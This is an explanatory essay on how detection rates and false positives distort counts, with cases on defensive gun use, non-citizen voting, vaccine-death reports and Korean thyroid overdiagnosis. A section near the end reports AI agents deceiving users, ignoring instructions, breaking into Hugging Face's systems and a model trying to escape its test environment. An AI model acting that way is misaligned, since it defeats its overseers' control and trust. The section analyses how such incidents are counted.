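Some survey answers can be checked directly. *It’s JAMA time, baby! Junk science presented as public health research* summarises examples that Hemenway collected in a 1997 article. About 1.5 percent of American adults were paying members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), according to the NRA's own figures, but 4 to 10 percent of people in national telephone surveys said they were. Fewer than 3 percent of households bought Sports Illustrated, but 15 percent of respondents claimed to subscribe. This suggests that more than one in ten respondents answered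 incorrectly, even if they had no reason to lie about a sports magazine.

### How often do Americans defend themselves with guns?

Hemenway mainly criticised a survey by the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz. Of the 4,977 people they interviewed, 1.33 percent reported using a gun in self-defence during the previous year, which scales up to 2.55 million people nationwide. The government's National Crime Victimization Survey gave 116,398 incidents a year for 1993 and 1994, according to the National Academies. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 22.

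Hemenway argued that response errors could make the larger figure ten times too high. The 1.33 percent was about 66 people. If the true figure was 250,000 a year, only six or seven of them had used a gun in self-defence, and the other 60 or so were mistaken or lying. A false-positive rate of 1.2 percent would be enough to cause this. *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of another national telephone survey, points out that a few false reports can inflate the total even if nobody who really used a gun in self-defence reports it.

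Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied that Hemenway had considered only false positives, when the error in the estimate depends on the balance between false positives and false negatives. They thought false negatives were far more common. Many defenders were carrying a gun illegally and had good reason to hide the incident from a stranger on the telephone. They could do so just by saying "no", whereas someone who invented an incident had to give as many as 19 consistent answers and then confirm the story when a supervisor called back.

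Kleck and Gertz are right about the balance, which is the same as that between coffee grounds and missed ants. The 19 answers also work well against jokers and careless listeners, but they do little to catch someone who describes a real event from 14 months ago as if it had happened within the year, a common error that survey researchers call telescoping. That person can give all 19 answers correctly and repeat them to a supervisor. Someone who started a fight and sincerely remembers it as self-defence can do the same, although Kleck and Gertz calculated that such fights could explain only a small fraction of their cases.

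Their best evidence on false negatives comes from drug tests. In one study of 114 people under arrest, hair analysis showed that 85 had used cocaine. Of those, 61 denied it, and nobody who tested negative claimed to have used it. In another study, 16 of 86 people falsely denied using cocaine, and one reported drug use that the hair test did not confirm.

This is good evidence that people hide illegal behaviour, but weak evidence about whether f is below 1 percent. Only 29 of the people under arrest tested negative. None of them made a false claim, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 10 percent. In the other study, there was one false claim among at most 70 non-users, a rate of at least 1.4 percent. That single case could be a fluke or a failure of the hair test, but if the rate is accurate, it is high enough to account for every defensive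 gun use in the survey.

Kleck and Gertz also gave their own example, in which 96 of 5,000 people had used a gun in self-defence, half of them denied it, and ten other people falsely claimed to have done so. They said this would produce a measured rate of 1.32 percent, close to the survey's. Their numbers give 58 in 5,000, or 1.16 percent, against a true rate of 1.92 percent. Whether the survey overestimates or underestimates defensive gun use therefore depends largely on whether about ten people or about 60 gave false reports, which nobody had measured.

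Injury counts provide an outside check. About 8 percent of the people who reported defending themselves said they had wounded someone, which would mean some 200,000 people shot each year. That is twice the number of firearm injuries and deaths that reach hospitals and morgues, according to *Defensive gun use*, a study of news reports. Kleck and Gertz answered that they had warned against using this small part of their sample, and that wounded criminals avoid hospitals because doctors must report gunshot wounds to the police. But even if every gunshot patient had been shot in self-defence, another 100,000 wounded people a year would have had to avoid hospitals. This is strong evidence against the claims of wounding and a reason to doubt the other reports of self-defence.

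Kleck and Gertz were reassured by a later survey, sponsored by the National Institute of Justice, that gave 2.45 million. Agreement between two surveys makes chance a less likely explanation, but if both ask nearly everyone about something rare, they can have the same false-positive rate and so the same error.

The government survey avoids much of this problem because its interviewers ask about self-defence only after someone has reported a crime. This removes most of the non-cases before they can give a false answer. But the survey also has a lower p, because the interviewers do not ask directly about guns and a victim who used one illegally may not mention it. The Trace (2022), a news site that covers gun violence, reports that the RAND Corporation found 2.5 million "not plausible" but thought the government's figures were probably too low.

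Narrowing the group also helps in newer surveys. *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use* (Anestis, Burke and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 3,000 adults who had access to a gun. Twenty of them, or 0.7 percent, said they had shown a gun in the past year to someone who was threatening them. A false-positive rate of 0.7 percent could still explain all 20.

The dispute has continued in court. By December 2024, lawyers had cited William English's 2021 National Firearms Survey in roughly 65 briefs. Azrael, Blocher and colleagues, including Hemenway, concluded in *A Critique of Findings on Gun Ownership, Use, and Imagined Use* (2025) that the survey does not provide a reliable estimate of defensive gun use. English (2024) had defended the survey as an important contribution and said that legal demands had delayed its submission to a journal.

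Since August 2026, the CDC's website has again given a range of 60,000 to 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year, according to *CDC Restores Basic Armed Citizen Data* (2026) in the NRA's magazine American Rifleman. The top of the range is about 42 times the bottom, and the evidence against the top is much better than the evidence for any particular lower figure.

### Do non-citizens vote in US elections?

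A survey can also go wrong by putting people in the wrong group. Richman, Chattha and Earnest (2014), in *Do non-citizens vote in U.S. elections?*, used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an internet survey of 32,800 people in 2008, of whom 339 said they were not citizens. Richman and colleagues looked for signs of voting in the respondents' own answers and in official voting records.

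| Evidence of voting in 2008 | Non-citizens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said they voted, or had a recorded vote, or both | 38 | 11.3% |
| Best estimate | 21 | 6.4% |
| Said they voted and had a recorded vote | 5 | 1.5% |

The best estimate, 6.4 percent, came from using the 71 people who had both answered the question and been matched to records to correct the other respondents' answers. With 19.4 million adult non-citizens in the country, that would be about 1.2 million votes. Richman and colleagues gave a range from 38,000 to 2.8 million, which also allowed for sampling error.

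The researchers knew that some of the 339 might be citizens who had ticked the wrong box. They found that the self-described non-citizens who voted resembled those who did not in race, location and attitudes, and concluded that the vast majority really were non-citizens. That is probably true, but citizens vote so much more often than non-citizens that a small minority of citizens among the 339 could have cast all the votes.

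In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner show how a small rate of response error can inflate a count of rare cases. Suppose a survey includes 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens, and one citizen in 1,000 mistakenly reports being a non-citizen. About 19 citizens then join the non-citizen group. If 70 percent of them vote, the group will include 13 voters even if no actual non-citizen has ever voted. The apparent voting rate among non-citizens would be 13 out of 519, or 2.5 percent.

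The error rate came from people who took the survey in both 2010 and 2012. About 0.1 percent of those who called themselves citizens in 2010 called themselves non-citizens in 2012, which is usually a mistake. At that rate, about 32 of the 339 people recorded as non-citizens in the 2008 survey would actually be citizens. At 70 percent turnout they would cast about 23 votes, slightly more than the 21 in the best estimate.

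That calculation assumes that people who tick the wrong box vote as often as other citizens, but they appear to vote less often. Of the 20 people who changed their answer from citizen to non-citizen between surveys, only three had a recorded vote in 2010, when 14 would be expected. Ansolabehere and colleagues treated the low number as further support for their explanation. It could equally mean that some of the 20 were non-citizens who had ticked the wrong box in 2010, or that careless respondents are less likely to vote. If 15 percent of the 32 misplaced citizens voted, they would account for five votes, which matches the lowest count in the table but is well below the best estimate.

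The stronger evidence comes from people who were asked about their citizenship twice. Among the 85 who said they were non-citizens in both years, nobody had a recorded vote in 2010. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that the likely share of non-citizens who vote is zero. But by the rule of three, finding no voters among 85 people only puts the share below about 3.5 percent, which could still mean up to 680,000 votes. The result is hard to reconcile with the 6.4 percent estimated for 2008, but it is compatible with the 2.2 percent that Richman and colleagues estimated for 2010, because at that rate a group of 85 would include no voters about 15 percent of the time.

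Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017) accepted in a reply that small errors can badly distort estimates for small groups, and proposed remedies, including asking the same people again. *Non-Citizen Voting Revisited* (2020) gives some of their figures. Of 47 people who called themselves non-citizens in both 2010 and 2012, five were registered to vote in 2012 and one had a recorded vote. One in 47 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 11 percent. The recorded vote may also have been matched to the wrong person. Ansolabehere and colleagues described one such voter in 2012, probably the same person, who had said in both surveys that she was not registered. They thought the record belonged to somebody else.

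The survey therefore gives no good reason to believe there were a million illegal votes, but it is also too small to show there were none. Five registrations among 47 people are harder to dismiss than one vote, though both depend on matching names to records. Checking the citizenship papers of the few self-described non-citizens with recorded votes would have been far more informative than adding thousands of citizens to the survey.

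### Multipliers borrowed from other problems

False positives become more serious when someone multiplies them by a large factor measured on a different kind of case. This happened with reports of deaths after COVID-19 vaccination. Anyone can submit a report to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, without proof that a vaccine caused the event. In 2021 Steve Kirsch, a technology entrepreneur who campaigns against the vaccines, compared the system's reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, with the rate that a Boston hospital group had found among its own staff. The comparison suggested that the system had received reports of only one case in 41, and Kirsch then used 41 as the multiplier for deaths.

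Reporting rates differ too much between reactions for one multiplier to work for all of them. In 2020, before the COVID-19 vaccines were available, CDC researchers estimated that the system received reports of 13 to 76 percent of anaphylaxis cases, depending on the vaccine, and 12 to 64 percent of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The multipliers for these serious reactions therefore ranged from 1.3 to about 8. In a 1995 comparison, the system had received reports of 72 percent of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but fewer than 1 percent of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Using the rash multiplier for polio would have made the estimated total more than 70 times too high.

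These rates may not apply to COVID-19 vaccines, but there is no good reason to expect deaths to be reported as rarely as the 41 implies. US rules required vaccinators to report any death they learned of after a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever its cause.

That rule also guaranteed many false positives. If 100 million people receive a vaccine and die at the usual rate of about 0.9 percent a year, about 17,000 will die within a week of the injection by coincidence. The real number would be lower, because people close to death are less likely to be vaccinated. Suppose the system receives 5,000 reports of deaths, of which the vaccine caused 50, and that half of the deaths it caused are reported. The vaccine then caused 100 deaths in total. Multiplying all the reports by 41 gives 205,000, mostly because 4,950 of the reported deaths were coincidences. Investigators have to work out which reported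 deaths the vaccine caused before correcting for unreported ones.

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Workplace safety managers have borrowed this ratio ever since to infer hundreds of hidden near misses from one serious accident, or to predict a serious accident from a run of minor ones.

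Nobody can check how Heinrich arrived at these numbers. Fred Manuele, a safety specialist, later looked for the original records and could not find them. The 300 is especially doubtful, because people rarely tell an insurer about an accident that hurt nobody. Even if the ratio was right for the accidents in Heinrich's files, it would be an average over very different dangers. A fall from a roof is far more likely to injure a worker than a trip on a carpet. A roofing company with 29 minor cuts and no falls has learned little about its chance of a death, and reducing only the number of cuts may leave that chance unchanged.

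### One case reported many times

Duplicate reports are false positives that begin with a real case. If three flatmates see the same ant and each mention it, the householder has three reports of one ant. A patient, a doctor and a drug company can also each report the same drug reaction. Dividing the number of reports by p scales up the duplicates too, so the householder needs to match reports of the same ant before estimating the total.

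Matching is hardest when animals have only natural marks, such as DNA in droppings or the pattern on a whale's tail. When researchers fail to recognise an animal they have already recorded, they add a "ghost", an animal that does not exist, to their records. Like missed matches in lists of names, ghosts make a capture-recapture estimate too high. *Population size estimation with capture-recapture in presence of individual misidentification* (Fraysse, Choquet and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which ignoring such errors produced estimates up to five times too high.

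The usual precaution is to discard poor samples, but Fraysse and colleagues mention several surveys that lost 20 to 40 percent of their samples that way. They tested a model that keeps the poor samples and estimates how often identification fails. In simulations where each search caught at most 20 percent of the animals, the model could not reliably distinguish ghosts from real animals seen once. It did much better when they added information of the kind a laboratory could get by testing its method on 100 known animals. Even then, when each search caught only 10 percent of the animals, the estimates were about 10 percent too low.

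## When a count rises, is the problem growing or is the search getting harder?

A count can be badly wrong and still show a trend. If a householder misses 99 ants in every hundred each month, and the count goes from 30 to 60, the total has probably about doubled. Nobody needs to know p to work that out, but p does have to stay the same. For average counts,

later count / earlier count = (later total / earlier total) × (later p / earlier p)

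The ratio of the counts equals the ratio of the totals only if the last factor is 1 and any false positives rise or fall in proportion to the real cases. In the kitchen below, half the ants leave between May and June, but the householder gets worried and looks for three times as long.

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Ants in the kitchen | 300 | 150 |
| Minutes spent looking | 10 | 30 |
| Detection probability, p | 0.02 | 0.06 |
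| Average count | 6 | 9 |
| Average count per minute | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The count rises by half while the total falls by half.

If the total stays the same, though, better searching can raise a count to at most 1/p times its earlier value, where p is the share the earlier search found. American victims say 75 percent of motor vehicle thefts are reported to the police, so fuller reporting could raise the police count by at most a third, and a doubling would require more thefts. The May search of the kitchen found 2 percent of the ants, so that count could rise fiftyfold without any new ants.

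### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

In 2011, South Korean doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, but the death rate from it remained stable, as Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014). They blamed the rise on overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. The national cancer screening programme that South Korea began in 1999 did not cover the thyroid, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and often offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*.

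If better searching explains the whole rise, doctors in 1993 found fewer than one in 15 of the thyroid cancers that a 2011 search would have found. That is believable for tumours too small for a patient to notice. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, checked the medical records of 5,796 patients to see how doctors had found each tumour. Between 1999 and 2008 the diagnosis rate rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people, and tumours smaller than 20 mm made up 94 percent of the increase. The rate for tumours under 10 mm found by screening rose about 55-fold.

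Large tumours are a better guide to the total, because patients tend to notice them even without a scan. The rate of tumours of at least 30 mm that doctors found by investigating symptoms was 0.97 per 100,000 in both 1999 and 2008. The confidence interval allows for a change of about 28 percent in either direction, so there could have been a modest real increase, but not one close to sixfold.

Park and colleagues also found ten times as many tumours under 10 mm among patients who had gone to the doctor with symptoms. This increase could be real, since nobody had screened these patients, but it could also come from doctors using ultrasound more often to investigate symptoms and finding tiny tumours unrelated to the complaint. Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, a newsletter for patients, cited the increase in cancers found through symptoms as a reason not to rule out a true rise altogether.

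Comparing rich and poor patients gives separate evidence for overdiagnosis. In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, Koreans with high incomes had more screening and more diagnoses, but those with low incomes had a higher death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, people with high incomes had lower rates of both illness and death. If the extra thyroid diagnoses had reflected more dangerous cancer, the high-income group would probably have had the higher death rate. Better treatment for the rich could explain part of the difference in death rates.

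### What a flat death rate proves

The number of deaths depends on how many people have a dangerous cancer and on how likely it is to kill them. A fifteenfold rise in dangerous cancers could leave deaths unchanged only if treatment had become about 15 times as effective over the same years, and Park and colleagues say there was no major improvement. The unchanged death rate is therefore strong evidence that most of the extra cancers diagnosed were not dangerous.

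The lack of change in deaths doesn't rule out a smaller increase in dangerous cancers. If these cancers had become 25 percent more common and treatment had cut the chance of dying by 20 percent, deaths would be the same, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Thyroid cancer can also take many years to kill, so deaths in 2011 partly reflect how many people developed it long before.

H. Gilbert Welch, one of the three authors, told The ASCO Post that if screening had been saving lives, the death rate would have fallen or risen more slowly instead of staying "perfectly flat". This is less convincing, partly because the death rate wasn't perfectly flat. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) found that it had been falling since 2002 for men and 2004 for women. Earlier research found that it had been rising from 1985 until then. The rate looked stable overall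 because the rise was followed by a fall. Screening might have contributed to the fall, although 2002 seems early for that with a cancer that usually grows slowly.

A small benefit from screening would also be hard to detect. *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer* gives a death rate of 0.5 per 100,000, which is very roughly 250 deaths a year in a country of 50 million. A count of 250 typically varies by about 16 through chance alone, so if screening saved ten people a year, the drop in deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance.

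We would have to weigh those ten lives against the harm from treating everyone else. About two-thirds of the patients had radical surgery to remove the thyroid and needed replacement hormones for life. According to insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had surgery, 11 percent of the patients had damage to the glands that control calcium and 2 percent had a paralysed vocal cord.

### When doctors searched less

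Diagnoses peaked in 2012 and then dropped. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, put the rate at 91.9 per 100,000 in 2012 and 50.6 in 2015. The study of income differences gives higher rates for the same years, 115.0 and 63.5, but both studies show a fall of 45 percent. Deaths did not track either the rise or the fall in diagnoses, and it is hard to think of anything that would nearly halve the true number of new cancers in three years.

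*South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn and Welch, 2015) reported a sharp fall in thyroid operations after overdiagnosis became a public issue. Oh and colleagues object that the debate took off only in 2014, when diagnoses had already been falling for a year. They point instead to Korean guidelines from 2010, which advised against needle biopsies of lumps smaller than 5 mm unless there were other signs of cancer. Both explanations involve a fall in p, the chance that an existing cancer is found.

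Oh and colleagues also suggest that doctors were running out of tumours to find. Surgeons remove most of the tumours that doctors discover, so each year of heavy screening leaves fewer for the next. If a kitchen has 100 ants and a householder finds and removes 30 percent of those left each evening, the expected counts for the first three evenings are 30, 21 and about 15. Doctors who keep searching just as hard would likewise find fewer tumours each year, even if as many people as ever would have had one without the surgery.

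Kim and colleagues worried that doctors had begun to miss dangerous cancers. Patients diagnosed in 2013 had 0.76 deaths from thyroid cancer per 1,000 years of follow-up, while those diagnosed in 2018 had 2.70, about three and a half times as many. Some increase was inevitable because fewer people with harmless tumours, who had kept the rate low, were being diagnosed. With 45 percent fewer patients and the same number of deaths, the rate would rise to about 1.4, or 1.8 times the 2013 rate.

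Some of the rest of the increase may come from the follow-up, which ended in 2019. Patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed for at most two years, and people whose cancer is already advanced at diagnosis tend to die early. Comparing only the first year after diagnosis avoids this problem. On that measure, patients diagnosed from 2015 to 2018 did about as badly as those diagnosed from 2005 to 2011, and those diagnosed at the height of the screening did best. Kim and colleagues also cite studies in which the cancer's death rate in the whole population kept falling into the late 2010s. Missed cancers would eventually raise that rate, so the fall is reassuring, but the disease is slow and it is too soon to be sure.

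Diagnoses have since risen again. Doctors found 35,440 cases in 2023, according to *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*, up from an average of about 27,500 a year from 2014 to 2016. The population is older now, and nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the disease is more common without knowing how many scans and biopsies doctors performed.

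### Correcting for a changing search

The simplest remedy is to divide the count by search effort. This works in the first example, where ants seen per minute and the total both fall by half, because p is small enough to be nearly proportional to the time spent looking. But if ten minutes of looking finds half of 100 ants, the next ten minutes finds only half of the rest, and 30 minutes finds about 87. The number seen per minute then drops from 5 to 2.9, a fall of 42 percent, even though the number of ants in the kitchen hasn't changed.

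The unit used to measure search matters too. The share of Korean needle biopsies that led to a cancer diagnosis fell from 36.5 percent in 2004 to 25.1 percent in 2011, while diagnoses rose sharply. Oh and colleagues read this as a sign that fewer undiagnosed tumours remained. But the share would also have fallen if doctors had started taking biopsies from less suspicious lumps. An extra biopsy in 2011 would then have been a less productive unit of search than one in 2004.

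Another remedy is to follow an outcome that is hard to miss, so that p stays close to 1. Deaths are the usual choice. Anaplastic thyroid cancer, a rare and very aggressive type, is nearly as good because patients become seriously ill so quickly. Oh and colleagues found no significant change in its rate between 1999 and 2016. But screening mostly finds papillary cancer, a different type, which could have had a real increase without affecting the anaplastic rate.

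Outcomes that are hard to miss, such as deaths and large tumours, can also reveal a real increase. In the United States, the thyroid cancer diagnosis rate doubled between 1999 and 2014, from 7.32 to 14.92 per 100,000, according to *Trends and disparities in thyroid cancer related mortality from 1999 to 2023*. Deaths rose by 0.8 percent a year from 1992 to 2012, or 17 percent in total. Park and colleagues cite a US study in which large tumours had become more common as well as small ones. Most of the American rise could still be due to better detection, but the case that some of it was real is much stronger than in Korea.

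A householder can also keep one part of the search the same, by checking the same counter for ten minutes every evening and listing any ants found in longer searches separately. The evening counts can then be compared with each other. The US crime survey did something similar in 2024 by giving half its sample the old questionnaire. A constant method removes the changes in p that the searcher causes, but p may still vary for other reasons, for example if ants come out more in hot weather.

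If the search has already changed, the only direct solution is to measure p again. Suppose the householder scatters 20 dead ants before each of two searches. The first search finds 5 dead ants and 10 live ones, so p is 0.25 and the estimated total is 40 live ants. The second finds 15 dead ants and 15 live ones, so p is 0.75 and the estimated total is 20. The count of live ants has again risen by half, while the estimated total has halved.

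Both measurements of p are subject to chance. With 20 planted ants each time, the 95 percent interval for the increase in p runs from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 6.7. The change in the total could therefore be anything from a 78 percent fall to an 11 percent rise, even without counting chance variation in the number of real ants seen. With 200 planted ants each time and the same success rates, the range would narrow to a fall of between 36 and 61 percent.

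### Reports of AI agents misbehaving

Counts of misbehaviour by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) rose quickly in 2026, and so did the number of people looking for it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system seemed to deceive its user or ignore instructions. It counted 65 separate incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold.

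Dividing one by the other leaves a 2.9-fold increase, so a general rise in chatter probably doesn't explain all of it. But the number of posts is a poor measure of p, the chance that a user notices an incident, saves the evidence and publishes it. If p had risen 4.9-fold, there need not have been any more incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more attention and better reporting could explain the rise. Even if the total did grow, the reason may be that more people were using agents, not that the agents behaved worse.

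Whether the count appears to rise also depends on which months are compared. *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (The News International, 2026) reports that the same research centre logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double June's total. July's total was about the same as that for the month to 12 March. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes how, also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News of such a break-in can prompt people to report things they would otherwise have ignored.

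METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of the 24 from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and the other three come from OpenAI. The list is good evidence that such incidents happen, but it can't show which company has the most, because a company that published nothing would add no public cases however many it had. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

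There are certainly many more cases than those 44. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public. Dividing 44 by that number would not give p, because METR chose clear, well-described cases, while the larger figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

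The larger figure also doesn't show that misbehaviour is becoming more common. Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. One Anthropic model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in which it could not otherwise complete the task. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 incidents and two million would produce 30,000, even if the model stayed the same. The 1.5 percent rate already accounts for the number of runs, but it applies only to that unusual test and is a poor guide to ordinary use. Repeating the test on each new model would show whether the rate was rising, as long as newer models were no better at recognising a test and behaving differently during it.

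## Why do people misjudge totals from what they see?

Most people who see three ants guess the total instead of calculating a posterior. Psychologists have tested such guesses with problems that have a correct answer.

### Marbles in an urn

In one series of experiments, online volunteers read about an urn with an unknown number of marbles. Someone draws ten at random, returns them, then draws five, some of which may be repeats. This is a capture-recapture problem, but the volunteers had no formula for it. The instructions gave a maximum of 50 or 100 marbles and no reason to think any total below that was more likely than another, so the correct answers in the table are posterior means with a flat prior.

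| Maximum | Repeats among the five | Correct answer | Volunteers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 40 | 38 |
| 100 | None | 71 | 68 |
| 50 | Four | 17 | 21 |
| 100 | Four | 18 | 32 |

The volunteers did very well when there were no repeats. Four repeats out of five mean the urn is almost certainly small, so doubling the maximum should hardly change the guess. But it raised their average guess by half.

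Another 181 volunteers judged every possible number of repeats. They were most confident when all five marbles were repeats, although their guesses in that case were nearly their least accurate. They had some reason for confidence, since five repeats leave the narrowest range of plausible totals, but they still guessed too high. Psychology graduate students and postdocs who tried the task gave similar answers, so training in research may not help much.

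The urn is easier to judge than a kitchen because every marble has the same chance of being drawn, and the volunteers know it. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to judge totals from cases that somebody else selected.

### Causes of death in the newspaper

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told volunteers in Oregon that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The researchers also counted the deaths that the local newspaper reported on 184 days spread over a year. Dividing the count for each cause by the number of deaths expected from it nationwide in 184 days gives a rough estimate of p, the chance that a death from that cause appeared in the paper.

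| Cause | US deaths a year | Deaths in the paper | Rough p | Volunteers' estimate of deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 90 | 36 | 79% | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 278 | 3% | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 29 | 0.2% | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 0 | – | 2,138 |
| All diseases | 1,740,450 | 111 | 0.01% | 80,779 |

(The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that a few enormous answers can't dominate.)

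The newspaper reported almost ten times as many homicides as suicides, though suicide was more common. The volunteers also wrongly put homicide first, but only by about a quarter, which was much closer to the true ratio than the newspaper's counts were. Either they allowed for most of the newspaper's selective reporting or they knew about these deaths from other sources.

In absolute numbers, these volunteers underestimated homicide deaths by more than half, though people often cite this research as evidence that the public overestimates them. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, with the changeover at about 800 deaths a year in this group. Some causes also departed from that trend. The estimate for homicide was about twice what the trend predicted, and the estimate for diabetes was about a third of what it predicted.

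People's absolute estimates also depended on the example they were given. A second group, told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, estimated 3,691 homicides, compared with the first group's 8,441. The departures from the trend were much more consistent across the two groups, with a correlation of 0.91.

News coverage accounts for about a third of the variation in those departures, which had a correlation of just under 0.6 with the number of deaths the newspaper reported. But the volunteers put deaths from pregnancy, childbirth and abortion at nearly three times the level the trend predicted, even though the newspaper had reported none.

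In a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic reported in 1979 that they had found about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases. By the figures in the table, diseases killed about 92 times as many people. According to *Availability*, an essay on the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, errors in people's judgments correlated with skewed coverage in two newspapers at 0.85 and 0.89. *Availability* also notes that this doesn't show which came first. Newspapers may make murders memorable, or they may report murders because readers already find them memorable.

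Pachur's *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* revisits the claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death. The homicide figures lend some support to the view in its subtitle, since the volunteers' estimates were far less skewed than the newspaper's coverage.

Warning people about the problem did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed new volunteers 19 comparisons that earlier volunteers had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to do better. Some also read an explanation of how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments. They improved 54 percent of the answers, compared with 52 percent for the others. The explanation may not have helped because people who know that a newspaper favours murders still don't know by how much.

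News coverage still overrepresents dramatic deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of those deaths and received 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the News*, which covered 14 risks from 1999 to 2020, also found far more coverage of sensational risks than of chronic illness.

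The three outlets in the 2023 comparison made very similar choices about which murders to cover, despite their different politics. A reader who compares two of them will find mostly the same murders in both, and may wrongly conclude that little is missing.

The effect of this on readers is harder to show. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33 percent of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely or never followed it. Coverage may cause some of that worry, but people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason both to worry and to follow the news.

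### Why people overestimate small groups

People also overestimate small shares when the news has little to do with it. In January 2022 the polling company YouGov asked Americans what proportion of adults belonged to various groups. The average guess for transgender people was 21 percent and the median was 12 percent, but the true figure was about 1 percent. The result regularly goes viral, with people sharing it as proof that Americans are badly informed.

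Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, argues that it proves nothing of the kind. Guesses can't go below zero, so mistakes about a very small group are nearly all too high. Suppose half the respondents know the right answer and the other half pick a number between 0 and 100 at random. The average guess for a group that makes up 1 percent of adults is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 50 = 25.5 percent

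When a group makes up 90 percent of the total, the average estimate is 70 percent. The same mistakes lead people to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, as in the estimates of deaths.

Random guessing could also explain the urn results. If a third of the volunteers had picked a possible number up to 100 at random and the rest had answered correctly, the average answers would have been 67 with no repeats and 30 with four, close to the actual averages of 68 and 32.

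Navarro offers the half-and-half model only as a simplification, and it doesn't match the survey's median. If 41 percent of people guessed at random and everyone else knew the answer, the average would be 21 percent, as in the survey, but the median would be 1 percent. The actual median was 12 percent, so at least half the respondents gave answers 12 or more times the true figure.

Hedging is a better explanation for that. Someone with little information can sensibly compromise between what they have seen and what seemed plausible beforehand. With a flat prior on every share from 0 to 100 percent, a person who thinks of m people and finds k of them in the group should estimate

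(k + 1) / (m + 2)

Someone who thinks of eight people, none of them transgender, would estimate that 10 percent of people are transgender. If they thought of 98 people, again none of them transgender, they would estimate 1 percent. A reasonable method can therefore produce a guess of 10 percent from very little evidence.

But the flat prior is hard to defend when someone applies it to one group after another. The average guesses in the survey were 27 percent for Muslims, 30 percent for Jews and 33 percent for atheists. Each guess could be a sensible hedge on its own, but together they leave only about 10 percent for Christians and everyone else, which is far too low.

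People knew roughly which groups were larger. They guessed 30 percent for vegetarians, who make up about 5 percent of adults, and 21 percent for transgender people. Navarro fitted a line through all 45 questions, and the guess for transgender people was more accurate than the line predicted. The guess for gun ownership was more clearly wrong. The true figure was 32 percent, and the line predicted a guess of 43 percent, but people guessed 54 percent. Hedging towards 50 percent can't explain a guess above it, so something must have made guns seem more common than they are.

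### What people have reason to hide

In *Social Dark Matter*, Duncan Sabien argues that anything people have a strong incentive to hide is many times more common than it seems, a rule he calls the Law of Prevalence. The share of left-handed people rose from 3 to 12 percent once adults stopped punishing children for left-handedness, which would mean that three in four left-handers had been hidden or suppressed. For things with a stronger stigma, Sabien thinks it is reasonable to guess that the true number is 10 or even 100 times the apparent one.

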